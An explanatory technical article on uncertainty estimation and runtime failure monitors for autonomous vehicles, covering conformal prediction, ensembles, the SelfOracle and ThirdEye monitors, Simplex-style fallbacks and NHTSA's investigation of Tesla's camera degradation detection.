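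A path predictor usually offers several alternatives, such as going straight and turning right, and using several networks or dropout runs multiplies them. In the comparison described in *Evidential Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction*, this produced 30 candidates. With that many, one is more likely to land near the true path by chance, so a fair comparison must first group similar candidates and average each group. Averaging all 30 together would be worse, because if half go straight and half turn right, the average path cuts across the corner, where no car would drive.

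### Single-pass methods

Evidential networks try to separate the two cases in the entropy example without running anything twice. *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) traces them to work by Sensoy and colleagues in 2018. Instead of probabilities, the network outputs an amount of evidence e for each label, which is zero or more. With C labels,

α = e + 1 for each label

S = Σ α

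probability of a label = α ÷ S

uncertainty = C ÷ S

The α values define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible probabilities. The evidence works somewhat like a count of similar past examples. If the two labels are "person" and "signpost" and there is no evidence for either, S is 2, each label has a probability of 0.5 and the uncertainty is 1. If the evidence is 49 for each, as if the network had seen many similar shapes and half were people, S is 100 and the probabilities are still 0.5, but the uncertainty is 0.02.

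Evidential outputs added little running time in the test by Landgraf and colleagues, raising it from 59 to 73 milliseconds, but the results were poor. The half of the pixels marked as more uncertain contained only 51% of the errors, almost exactly what random marking would catch, and accuracy fell by nearly 6 points even after the researchers gave the evidence its own output layer. A likely reason is that the network learns how much evidence to output from its training images, and nothing in that training forces the evidence to be low for images unlike them. The test covered only one design on one task, and other versions may do better. *ELLIPSE* (2026) argues that dropout and ensembles are too slow for a robot to react in real time, and uses evidential outputs for the waypoints the robot will follow.

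Beemelmanns and colleagues measured unfamiliarity more directly. Their detector represents each candidate object as a list of 256 numbers. They fitted a second, small model to the lists of correctly detected training objects to calculate how common a new list would be among them. When the list is unusual, their software adjusts the temperature, which changes the confidence score. The small model adds about 9 milliseconds for 300 candidates.

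### Conformal prediction

Unlike these methods, conformal prediction gives a guarantee about how often the truth will lie within the stated range. It works with any predictor, however bad. It measures the predictor's errors on past cases left out of its training and uses them to set a margin for the next case.

The guarantee follows from a short counting argument. Suppose a developer has recordings of 99 cars and wants to draw a circle around the next car's predicted position that will contain its true position 90% of the time.

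1. For each of the 99 cars, measure the distance between the predicted and the true position. Call this the score.
2. The next car will also have a score, though nobody can measure it yet. That makes 100 scores in all.
3. Assume the 100 cars are exchangeable, which means that every order in which they might have appeared is equally likely. The next car's score is then equally likely to hold any rank from 1st to 100th (ignoring ties).
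4. The chance that it ranks among the 90 smallest is therefore 90%.
5. It ranks there exactly when it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the 99 recorded scores. So the developer uses that score as the radius.

With n recorded cases and an accepted miss rate δ, the radius is the score at rank (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. This version is called split conformal prediction because the developer splits the recorded cases from the training data. It adds almost no computation, since the car only has to look up a stored number.

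For a detected object, the score is 1 minus the probability the classifier gave the true label. The result is a set of labels instead of a circle. If the calculated threshold is 0.7, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.3. A shape with 0.6 for "person" and 0.35 for "signpost" gets both labels, and a cautious planner would brake because one of them is "person".

The 90% is an average over all the cases the car meets. Suppose 95% of drives are in clear weather, where the circle contains the true position 92% of the time, and 5% are in fog, where it does so 52% of the time. The average is 0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.52 = 0.90, so the guarantee holds even though the circle misses the true position almost half the time in fog. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* that no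 method can in general give an exact guarantee for each individual input without assumptions about the data.

The 90% is also an average over the different sets of recorded cases a developer might have collected. Long and colleagues tested this on nearly 50,000 paths from nuScenes. They drew 1,000 paths to set the radius, checked it on the rest, and repeated this 1,000 times. Coverage averaged 90.1%, but only 55% of the draws gave a radius that covered at least 90% of the remaining paths. Choosing a slightly higher rank brought every draw to at least 90% and widened the radius from 24.0 to 26.8 metres.

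A circle 24 metres in radius is wider than most roads. The radius was so large because the predictor calculated each car's future position by keeping its speed and heading constant for six seconds. Conformal prediction measures how inaccurate a predictor is but does not make it more accurate.

A guarantee for single points also does not carry over to a whole path. If a path had 12 points, each with 90% coverage, and the errors were independent, the car would stay inside all 12 circles only 28% of the time. Real errors tend to occur together, so the true figure is higher. Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees*, model how errors at successive moments are correlated. They also set separate margins along and across the lane, and for scenarios such as intersections and roundabouts, so that coverage is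 averaged over situations more like the one the car is in. One weakness is that they score errors using whichever of the predictor's several paths comes closest to the truth in each direction, and a planner does not know in advance which path that will be.

### Tests under distribution shift

Temperature scaling and conformal prediction both rely on an assumption that fails when a car leaves the conditions of its training data. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under such changes. They trained classifiers on clean photographs and tested them on copies with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths. Accuracy and calibration both worsened as the distortion grew. Temperature scaling did well on mild distortion, but its calibration error rose sharply on strong distortion. Ensembles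 performed best, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Single networks with twice as many filters did no better than ordinary ones, so the ensembles' advantage did not come from their size alone.

Those results made ensembles the standard recommendation, but recent tests on driving data only partly support it. Landgraf and colleagues trained their networks on clear street scenes and tested them on versions with artificial rain and fog. Accuracy fell from 77% to 47% in rain and 54% in fog. The table also includes test-time augmentation, which flips and rescales the image and compares the resulting predictions.

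| Method | Calibration error, clear / rain / fog (%) | Errors in the uncertain half, clear / rain / fog (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1.0 / 5.1 / 3.1 | 76 / 81 / 80 |
| Test-time augmentation | 1.8 / 0.8 / 7.5 | 81 / 84 / 77 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1.3 / 5.3 / 5.7 | 80 / 78 / 81 |
| Sub-ensemble | 0.7 / 7.1 / 4.8 | 92 / 83 / 89 |
| Evidential network | 5.0 / 12.2 / 14.3 | 51 / 75 / 67 |

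The sub-ensemble was the best calibrated method in clear weather but was worse calibrated than a single network in both rain and fog. It was still the best at locating errors in fog. Test-time augmentation had by far the best calibration in rain and nearly the worst in fog. A developer who chose a method from the clear-weather or rain results could easily have chosen badly for fog. A full ensemble might have done better than the sub-ensemble, whose ten final parts all received the same features. If the shared part produced misleading features in fog, all ten parts relied on them.

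Temperature scaling performed much as it had in 2019. Beemelmanns and colleagues tested their detectors under ten kinds of simulated camera and lidar corruption. In ordinary conditions, temperature scaling with a separate T for each class cut the camera detector's calibration error from 8.6% to 5.3%. Under corruption, it cut the error from 13.0% to 10.3%, and adjusting T for unfamiliar objects lowered the error only to 9.7%. A more flexible correction, which learns a separate curve for each class, reduced the error to 7.4%, or 7.2% with the adjustment for unfamiliarity. The flexibility of the correction therefore mattered more than whether it accounted for unfamiliarity. Beemelmanns and colleagues did not report how dropout and ensembles performed under corruption.

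For path prediction, a change in how cars are moving can matter more than a change of city. When Long and colleagues set the conformal radius in Boston and tested it in Singapore, the errors barely changed. But when they set it on cars driving straight and tested it on cars that were turning, a circle meant to contain the true position 90% of the time did so only 66.9% of the time, partly because their crude predictor doesn't account for turns. Versions of the method designed for distribution shift brought coverage back above 90%, but the circles grew from 20 metres to between 30 and 37, and the developer has to specify in advance how large a shift to allow for.

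Another approach is to update the radius continually as new errors come in. *ELLIPSE* points out that this requires the true answer during operation, which usually only a human annotator can supply for a robot's own waypoints. Predictions about other cars are easier to check, because the sensors can record where the cars went a few seconds later. Shu and colleagues propose using roadside sensors for this but have not tested the idea.

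Results for path prediction are also hard to compare because researchers have lacked a standard test under distribution shift. *ControlledShifts* (2026) provides one, with separate benchmarks for changes in road users' behavior and in road layout.

### End-to-end and vision-language models

Many newer systems replace the chain of detector, predictor and planner with a single end-to-end network that turns sensor data into a path. Such a network may never output a labelled object with a score, so the uncertainty estimate has to apply to the planned path. One option is a diffusion model, which starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a path. Different starting numbers give different paths, and the spread of these paths serves as the uncertainty estimate. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a planner of this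 kind and adds a simple rule based on its uncertainty. The rule raised the planner's driving score in a simulator by only 1.7%. A wide spread is ambiguous, because paths on both sides of a parked van may mean that the car has two good options.

Vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text, have so far done worse. Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested five of them, including Alpamayo 1.5, an Nvidia driving model that can plan a path and answer questions. The questions came from four collections, one based on French driving theory tests. The researchers added artificial glare, fog, motion blur and lens occlusion to the images. They measured calibration from the models' confidence, and discrimination from a separate uncertainty score that also accounts for how much the image contributed to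 the answer.

On the theory questions, discrimination was poor even with clean images, with AUROC ranging from 0.49 to 0.57 (0.5 is chance). DriveFusionQA, which was trained specifically for questions about driving, had the lowest calibration error of the five models, at 13.5%, and the worst discrimination, at 0.49. Alpamayo had the best discrimination, at 0.57, and the highest calibration error, at 24%.

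Glare hurt performance more on questions about nuScenes scenes, which depend more on what is visible. The accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B, a general-purpose model, fell from 42% to 30%, while its calibration error rose from 50% to 63%. If the model was overconfident throughout, as these figures suggest, its average confidence stayed at about 92% despite the drop in accuracy. When the researchers obscured parts of Alpamayo's view, its accuracy fell from 50% to 44%, but its discrimination improved from 0.52 to 0.61.

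These tests cover answers to questions, so they do not show how uncertain Alpamayo is about the paths it plans. Mammen and colleagues limited themselves to models of up to 10 billion parameters because larger ones would be slow and costly to run in a car. For the same reason, running even one of these models five times, as an ensemble would require, is unattractive.

### Can the two kinds of uncertainty be separated in practice?

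Researchers claim that many of these methods measure aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty, or both. Sicking and colleagues associate direct outputs mostly with aleatoric uncertainty and dropout and ensembles with epistemic uncertainty, and they note that leading approaches often combine the two. *ELLIPSE* says evidential learning estimates both kinds of uncertainty in a single pass. The best support for such claims is Kendall and Gal's finding that only epistemic uncertainty shrank as training data grew.

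Other evidence suggests that aleatoric and epistemic scores don't separate the two kinds of uncertainty as cleanly as their names imply. In experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues, for example, aleatoric scores were better than epistemic ones at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Landgraf and colleagues tried both the variance between runs, which measures disagreement, and the entropy of the average prediction, which mixes the two kinds. They used the entropy because it gave slightly better results.

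The split also depends on how confident each network is, which has little to do with what the training data lack. For example, temperature scaling with T = 2 changes the outputs of the five networks that gave 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.5 to 0.91, 0.91, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.5. The total is still 1 bit, but the average entropy rises from 0.26 to 0.55, so the epistemic part falls from 0.74 to 0.45, even though the networks have seen the same data and still favour the same labels. If they were overconfident before scaling, part of their apparent lack of knowledge was due to poor calibration.

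A high epistemic score gives a developer reason to suspect that more recordings of fog would help, but the more reliable test is to add some foggy images, retrain the networks and see whether they make fewer mistakes in fog.

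## Monitors that predict when a driving system is about to fail

An uncertainty estimate makes a car safer only if it changes what the car does. A runtime monitor, which is software that watches a driving system in operation and warns or intervenes when failure looks likely, makes that connection. It usually works in four steps:

1. Several times a second, the monitor calculates a score, such as how far the steering angles from five networks differ.
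2. It smooths the scores over time, for example by averaging the last few, so that one odd camera frame does not set off an alarm.
3. It compares the result with a threshold.
4. If the result is above the threshold, it triggers a fallback. The car slows down, stops, switches to a simpler controller or hands over to a person.

The choice of fallback depends on how early the warning comes. A car at 30 mph that brakes at a gentle 3 m/s² stops in about 30 metres. It covers 40 metres in three seconds, so a warning three seconds ahead gives it enough room to stop. At 45 mph, roughly the speed of the Uber car in Tempe, the same braking takes 67 metres, but the car covers only 60 in three seconds. Handing over to a driver who was reading may require an even earlier warning.

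Smoothing uses up some of this time. Successive frames look alike, so a shadow that raises the score in one frame will probably raise it in the next. Requiring two alarms in a row therefore prevents fewer false alarms than it would if frames were independent, in which case a 1% chance of a false alarm in each frame would become a 1 in 10,000 chance of two in a row.

### Selective prediction

Machine-learning researchers study a simpler version of the threshold problem called selective prediction, in which a model answers only when its confidence is high enough. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong.

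If a model makes 1,000 detections, 150 of them wrong, and answers every time, its coverage is 100% and its risk is 15%. If the 200 least confident detections contain 90 of the errors, declining them leaves 60 errors in 800, a risk of 7.5% at 80% coverage. If the 500 least confident contain 135 errors, declining them leaves 15 in 500, a risk of 3% at 50% coverage. Plotting these points gives the risk-coverage curve. A confidence score that can't separate wrong detections from correct ones gives a flat line at 15%, while one that ranks every wrong detection below every correct one reaches zero risk at 85% coverage.

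The curve shows what each threshold would achieve, but not which one to choose. It is also an imperfect fit for driving, because a moving car has to act in every frame and can't set a hard one aside, as a model sorting photographs can. One wrong steering angle also rarely matters, because the car can correct it a moment later. Driving monitors therefore try to predict failures of the whole car, such as leaving the road, instead of individual network errors.

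### Setting the threshold from costs

Suppose that a missed hazard costs 1,000 times as much as a needless stop, instead of 100 times as in the fog example, and that stopping always averts the hazard. If p is the chance of failure in the next few seconds, then

expected loss of driving on = 1,000 × p

expected loss of stopping = 1 × (1 − p)

The two are equal when p = 1/1,001, so the car should intervene whenever the chance of failure exceeds about 0.1%. If stopping prevented only half of the hazards, the threshold would rise to 1/501.

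The estimate therefore has to be accurate for very rare events. Suppose a monitor puts the chance of failure at 0.05% when it is really 0.5%. That gap of less than half a percentage point would barely change an ordinary measure of calibration error. But the car would calculate the expected loss of driving on as 0.5 when it is really 5, so it would drive on when it should stop. Checking such small probabilities also takes a lot of data. A developer would need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the true chance is below 0.1%.

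### Why most alarms are false

Many monitors output a score that is higher when conditions are less familiar, not a probability of failure. The developer sets the alarm threshold by choosing an acceptable rate of false alarms. The chance that an alarm signals a real failure then depends on how common failures are.

Suppose that one time window in 10,000 precedes a failure, and that a monitor catches 95% of failures and raises a false alarm in 1% of safe windows. In a million windows:

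real alarms = 95% of 100 = 95

false alarms = 1% of 999,900 = 9,999

share of alarms that are real = 95 ÷ 10,094 = 0.94%

Fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is real. If each window lasts three seconds, the car gets a false alarm about every five minutes and a real one about every nine hours.

By the cost rule, the car should still stop each time, because the 0.94% chance that an alarm is real is more than nine times the threshold of 0.1%. The 95 real alarms avert losses of 95,000, while the false ones cause losses of 9,999. But the rule assumes that every needless stop does the same small amount of harm. A taxi that stopped every five minutes would attract few passengers, and other drivers might run into it, as they often did with Uber's test cars. People who receive mostly false alarms may also start to ignore them. A developer could choose a milder fallback, such as slowing slightly, or reduce the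 false alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

### SelfOracle, ThirdEye and ensembles

Andrea Stocco, Paolo Tonella and their colleagues have tested a series of monitors in the same driving simulator since 2019. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss, Calzana and Tonella, 2019) introduced the first, SelfOracle. It uses only the camera images and no information from inside the driving network. Its main part is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. The researchers trained it on images from normal drives, so it rebuilds familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly. SelfOracle scores each frame by the average squared difference between the pixels of the original and rebuilt images, then averages the scores over recent frames.

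To set the threshold, the researchers fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive quantities, to the scores from normal driving. They chose the value that only a given share of normal scores, such as 5% or 1%, should exceed. This requires no examples of failures, which is useful because developers cannot anticipate every condition that might cause one.

The researchers used the Udacity simulator, in which a car drives alone around a track. They took three networks trained in sunshine to steer from camera images and ran them on three tracks at up to 30 mph, first in sunshine and then in darkness, rain, snow, fog and combinations of these. They counted a failure as caught if the alarm came in a three-second window that ended at least four seconds before the car crashed or left the road.

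At the 5% setting, the version with a variational autoencoder caught 77% of failures (405 of 526). It raised false alarms in 4.6% of windows in sunshine and 11.9% of safe windows in the altered conditions. At the 1% setting, it caught 56% of failures, with false alarm rates of 0.2% and 5.2%. The paper's introduction reports the 77% with a false alarm rate of 1%, but its results table does not support that combination.

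Almost 6% of the windows in the altered conditions preceded a failure, which is far more than in ordinary traffic. As a rough illustration, take the rate of 1 in 10,000 and the false alarm rates from sunny driving. About 1 alarm in 600 would be real at the 5% setting and 1 in 37 at the 1% setting. With a missed failure costing 1,000 needless stops, the losses per million windows would be:

no monitor = 100 × 1,000 = 100,000

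5% setting = 23 × 1,000 + 46,000 = 69,000

1% setting = 44 × 1,000 + 2,000 = 46,000

On these assumptions, the setting that catches fewer failures is the better choice.

SelfOracle performed almost as well when the researchers required a warning six seconds ahead. Stocco and Calzana caution that this may be because the weather on the tracks worsened gradually, so the images looked unusual long before anything went wrong. SelfOracle may have been detecting bad weather more than impending failure.

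A monitor that uses only the images also cannot detect a fault in the driving network when the scene is ordinary. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) therefore used attention maps, which mark the pixels that most affect the network's steering. These pixels lie mainly along the lane edges in normal driving, but many are in the background before a failure. One of the two best versions of ThirdEye measured how much the map changed from one frame to the next.

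The test included 349 failures. Bad weather caused about a third of them, and the rest came from networks that the researchers had deliberately damaged, for instance with wrongly labelled training data. That version detected 98% of the failures three seconds ahead, and 44% of its alarms were real. In one case, a damaged network drove straight on at a right-hand bend in sunshine. ThirdEye's score rose a few seconds before the car left the road, while SelfOracle's rose only afterwards.

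ThirdEye caught 98% of failures three seconds ahead when it used the highest score in each one-second window, but only 63% when it used the average. Averaging had smoothed away many of the brief spikes that came before a failure.

In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) replaced the attention maps with dropout and ensembles, and used the variance of the predicted steering angles as their score. They tested it on 265 failures of the same kinds in the same simulator. The table averages over severe weather, milder weather and damaged networks.

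| Monitor | Caught 1 second ahead (%) | Caught 3 seconds ahead (%) | Alarms that were real, 3 seconds ahead (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 100 | 84 | 71 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100 | 84 | 89 |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 98 | 83 | 34 |
| SelfOracle | 94 | 64 | 53 |
| ThirdEye | 93 | 82 | 24 |

The ensembles were clearly the best. They were also fast. Five networks took 2.5 milliseconds per image without a graphics processor. But each network occupied only 4.7 megabytes, so ensembles of driving models with billions of parameters would not be this fast.

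Several features of the study make the results look better than they would be on a road. According to the abstract, ensembles detected most failures "without any false alarms", but in severe weather only 42% of the five-network ensemble's alarms were correct. Grewal and colleagues also chose the best threshold for each monitor using the same failures they evaluated it on. Those failures came from recordings made for earlier work, so the networks that supplied the uncertainty scores were apparently not the ones that had been driving.

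The scores also depended heavily on how the monitors were evaluated. Grewal and colleagues adjusted the length of each window to the recording's frame rate and used a stricter threshold for SelfOracle. In severe weather, the share of SelfOracle's alarms that were real rose from 23% in the ThirdEye paper to 72% in their evaluation, while ThirdEye's share fell from 30% to 19%.

There was also too little normal driving to measure a very low false alarm rate. By the study's definition, false alarms occur only on drives in sunshine, which totaled three laps, or roughly 1,000 one-second windows. Even a monitor with no false alarms in 1,000 windows could have a true rate of 0.3%. If one window in 10,000 preceded a failure, a 0.3% rate would produce about 30 false alarms for every real one.

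None of the three studies connected the alarm to a fallback, so they do not show how many failures a warning would have prevented.

### Tests by other researchers

Results from outside the group are more mixed. *MarMot* (2023) compared several monitors, including its own, which checks whether a network steers consistently when software slightly alters or mirrors the image. SelfOracle was the most effective at detecting unusual external conditions for one of the driving networks. But the method used to set the monitors' thresholds often led to false alarms, and *MarMot* suggests that each monitor may need its own solution to this problem.

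SelfOracle did much worse in traffic. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) tested it on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, in two simulated scenarios. In one, other cars cut in on a highway. In the other, they turned across Apollo's path as it crossed a junction. The monitors had to flag the camera frames from the last three seconds before a collision.

The researchers compared SelfOracle with two checks that do not use learning. Time-to-collision uses two vehicles' positions and speeds to estimate how soon they will collide, and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) uses fixed formulas to check whether the car is keeping a safe distance. They also built FusionMonitor, which learns from simulated collisions what Apollo's detections, predictions, plans and control commands look like before a crash.

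| Monitor | Highway: frames caught at 5% / 1% false alarms (%) | Junction: frames caught at 5% / 1% false alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Time-to-collision | 23 / 0 | 22 / 2 |
| RSS | 32 / 11 | 27 / 10 |
| SelfOracle | 31 / 8 | 53 / 24 |
| FusionMonitor | 47 / 18 | 76 / 54 |

SelfOracle's weakness on the highway is unsurprising because a car cutting in on a clear day produces an ordinary image. FusionMonitor did better, but its developers trained and tested it on the same two types of scenario.

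Cheng and colleagues also measured how many collisions the monitors missed when they had to give several warnings in a row. When a single warning was enough, SelfOracle flagged 97% of the highway collisions in advance. A monitor could nearly match that by chance, because three seconds contained about 60 frames, and flagging 5% of them at random would flag at least one in 95% of cases. When the researchers required ten consecutive warnings, SelfOracle flagged 12% of the collisions and FusionMonitor flagged 35%.

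Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, tested SelfOracle on Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5, which plans paths and explains them in words. Annotators had judged 9 of 100 planned paths unsafe. One version of SelfOracle flagged 3 of the 9 and raised 16 false alarms, while another flagged none and raised 3 false alarms. The researchers' own monitor uses a language model to check whether the planned path matches the explanation. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge and lane information included, it flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe paths but also 18 safe ones.

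Nine unsafe paths are too few for a precise comparison. The test also left out 50 cases in which the explanation was unreliable, for example because it described a car in the next lane as being ahead. A monitor in a real car would have to recognise those cases first. Yu and colleagues point out that every monitor they tested gave many false alarms relative to correct ones, partly because only 9% of the paths were unsafe. On real roads, the share of unsafe paths would be far smaller.

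### Failure rates by situation

The chance that an alarm is real depends on the base rate of failures, which varies with driving conditions. For the monitor with 95% detection and 1% false alarms, that chance is 0.94% if one window in 10,000 precedes a failure on a clear day, but 49% if one in 100 does on a rainy night. This assumes that the monitor works equally well in both conditions, which is optimistic, since SelfOracle's false alarms more than doubled outside sunny conditions. A car with access to the failure rate for its current situation could respond more strongly to an alarm in the rain.

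Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose a way to estimate such rates. They divide the conditions a car may meet into situations, such as a dry, calm day or a wet, windy night, and count the successes and failures of one component in each. They suggest collecting the data in shadow mode, where the component processes real sensor data but has no control over the car. For each situation, they calculate two beliefs:

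belief that it works = successes ÷ (successes + failures + 2)

belief that it fails = failures ÷ (successes + failures + 2)

The uncertainty is the remainder, up to 1. Its formula is the same as in an evidential network, but the evidence is an actual count.

Suppose a pedestrian detector has succeeded 8 times and failed twice on wet nights. The belief that it will succeed is 0.67, the belief that it will fail is 0.17, and the uncertainty is also 0.17. After 8,000 successes and 2,000 failures, the beliefs are 0.8 and 0.2, and the uncertainty is almost zero. The developer needs more data in the first case, but in the second there is already enough data to conclude that the detector is unreliable on wet nights.

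CUBICS uses new evidence to update its estimate for the situation the evidence came from. The car may not identify that situation with certainty, so CUBICS divides the evidence among the possible situations. If the car assigns a 70% probability to rain, CUBICS counts 0.7 of a failure towards rain and 0.3 towards dry weather.

A single overall failure rate can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a component fails in 0.05% of cases in clear weather and 5% on wet nights, and wet nights make up a twentieth of driving. The overall rate is 0.3%. If each failure were a missed hazard, that rate would exceed the 0.1% threshold above, and a car using it would stop even in clear weather, when it should keep driving. When Herd and colleagues applied CUBICS to an object detector trained on real driving images, they found weak spots and gaps in the data that a single rate had hidden.

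CUBICS needs a lot of data. Supporting a failure rate below 0.1% takes 3,000 failure-free trials per situation, so eight situations would require 24,000 trials. Ten conditions with two values each give 1,024 situations, which would require about 3 million. Successive frames from one drive do not count as independent trials. CUBICS also assumes that the failure rate is roughly constant within each situation, so a single "rain" category would hide any difference in failure rate between drizzle and a cloudburst, which is the kind of difference the method is meant to reveal.

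### Pairing a learned driver with a verified fallback

A car that can estimate its chance of failure also needs something safe to do when that chance is high. In runtime assurance, a complex component is paired with a simple one that engineers can verify. The simple component monitors the complex one and overrides it when necessary. Lui Sha pioneered this approach for control systems with a design called Simplex, in which a high-performance controller runs the system until the system nears an unsafe state, and then a simple, verified controller takes over.

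A later version, Perception Simplex, applies the idea to obstacle detection. The learned system drives, while a separate safety layer looks for obstacles in the lidar data with a geometric algorithm that involves no learning. Engineers can prove that the algorithm detects any obstacle that is tall enough for its distance:

height ≥ k × distance + b

The constants k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. This rule gives a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. The layer checks only whether something is there and does not label it, so the changing labels in Tempe would not have affected it. It would still have needed a way to detect that Herzberg was walking into the car's path.

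Perception Simplex can respond only by bringing the car to a full stop. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) makes the response less drastic. When the safety layer rejects a plan, it first reports the broken limit to the learned system and requests a new plan. If the new plan passes the check, the car follows it. Otherwise, the safety layer takes over.

The safety proof relies on the fact that every action the car takes has either passed the check or come from the safety layer. The car therefore stays safe as long as the check never passes an unsafe action and the safety layer always has a safe action available. The second assumption is hard to meet, since stopping may not be safe on a busy highway with a truck close behind.

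A verified check also covers only the failures that its designers specified. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a simulated car faulty commands that made it skip a required checkpoint, enter a forbidden area or run out of its travel budget, without necessarily causing a collision. The car completed 44% of its missions without a monitor. A Simplex monitor that checked only for collisions and similar dangers detected none of these faults and left the completion rate at 44%. A monitor that simulated the consequences of each command several steps ahead raised the rate to 73% by rejecting bad commands and switching to cautious lane-following.

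Another monitor in the same test checked the mission rules using only the current state. It detected 41% of the faults, but mission success again stayed at 44% because its alarms often came too late. A monitor's detection rate is therefore of little use without evidence that its alarms leave the fallback enough time to work.

### Shared blind spots

The main objection to learned monitors, including ensembles, is that they may fail in the same situations as the driving system. For example, SelfOracle's autoencoder and the driving network it monitors are trained on the same kind of images. If both mistake a pale trailer for bright sky, the anomaly score stays low while the car drives towards the trailer.

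Blind spots that a monitor shares with the driving system can undo most of the monitor's benefit. If the driving system fails in 1 window in 10,000 and the monitor independently misses 5% of failures, 5 failures per million windows go undetected. If shared blind spots raise the miss rate to 50%, 50 go undetected. A developer who tests the monitor on artificial fog or deliberately damaged networks may measure a 5% miss rate when the rate in actual driving is 50%.

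Time-to-collision and RSS, which use fixed formulas instead of learning, caught few dangerous frames in the tests on Apollo. The researchers fed them positions and speeds from Apollo's own perception software, as a real car without a second source would have to do. If that software misses a car, the formulas miss it too. Cheng and colleagues also note that cars can move the same way just before a cut-in whether or not a collision follows, so accurate positions would not have solved the whole problem.

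A better solution is to give the check its own sensor data as well, as Perception Simplex does with lidar. The Volvo's factory-fitted braking system, which Uber had switched off, was an independent safeguard of this kind. Even then, the check may not be fully independent. Bansal and colleagues let their safety layer use the learned system's lane detection, reasoning that lane detection and obstacle detection do not use each other's output. But both may use the same camera, in which case fog would affect both. The lidar guarantee also has gaps, because its height rule excludes low objects at a distance.

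Developers can also search directly for scenarios that a monitor gets wrong. EvoEye repeatedly changes the positions, speeds and timing of the cars in its simulator to find these scenarios, then retrains the monitor on them. On unsafe scenarios that the monitor had previously missed, this raised its F1 score by up to 9.7 points more than the best alternative way of choosing scenarios did. The F1 score combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are real. The search can find only failures that the simulator can produce, so developers still need an independent check for hazards that nobody thought to simulate.

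## Tesla's system for detecting that its cameras cannot see

Researchers have tested most learned monitors only in simulators or on recorded drives, but Tesla has put one into customers' cars. Its degradation detection system is a runtime monitor meant to warn the driver when glare, fog or dust has impaired the car's cameras. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has been investigating crashes in such conditions since October 2024 and can seek a recall if it finds a defect.

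The system monitors Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, accelerates and brakes on city streets as well as highways. Despite the name, Tesla classes FSD as Level 2, or partial automation, so the driver must watch the road the whole time. If a camera fails, the car's only fallback is therefore the driver, who may not have had to steer or brake for an hour.

### Why a camera-only car needs this monitor

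Tesla's cars once had a front radar as well as cameras. Radar uses radio waves, which pass through fog and dust much better than light does, and sunlight does not drown them out. A car with both sensors can still use its radar when its camera images wash out. Tesla began removing the radar in May 2021, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026). It developed the degradation detection system as it made this change and sent it to new and existing cars in a software update, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the document that closed the first stage of the agency's investigation. NHTSA does not give Tesla's reasons, but the timing makes sense because a car that relies on cameras alone has to use the images themselves to determine whether they are good enough to drive on.

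Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, conceded in messages to Electrek that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone. He argued that no such radar existed and that ordinary radar added more noise than information. Electrek's writer pointed him to high-definition radars that already existed. Even if Musk was right about ordinary radar, removing it could make driving safer overall but more dangerous during the few minutes when the cameras fail, which are the subject of the investigation.

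Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", and in July 2026 NHTSA asked for the emails, test records and reports behind it. The agency thinks the document is relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. Its contents are not public, but Electrek guesses that it shows radar detecting hazards that cameras miss, which would fit the title.

How the monitor works is mostly confidential too. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a 24-part letter sent to Tesla on 2 July, the agency asks about two components, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", including how many training images each had, how many of those showed fog, glare or dust, and what cut-off score counts as a detection. These questions suggest that the components are classifiers trained on examples. Such a monitor may share blind spots with the driving network,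 because both depend on the same cameras. Sun glare that fills the image is probably easy to recognise. Thin dust is harder to recognise when it hides a car 100 metres ahead but leaves the rest of the picture looking normal.

### What NHTSA has found and what it suspects

NHTSA's investigation PE24031 initially covered four crashes and about 2.4 million Teslas. In one of the crashes, in November 2023, a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) described the suspected defect as a failure of the system's controls to react appropriately to reduced visibility. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers 3,203,754 cars and nine crashes. Its opening document, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), instead describes the suspected defect as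 a failure of the degradation detection system to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately.

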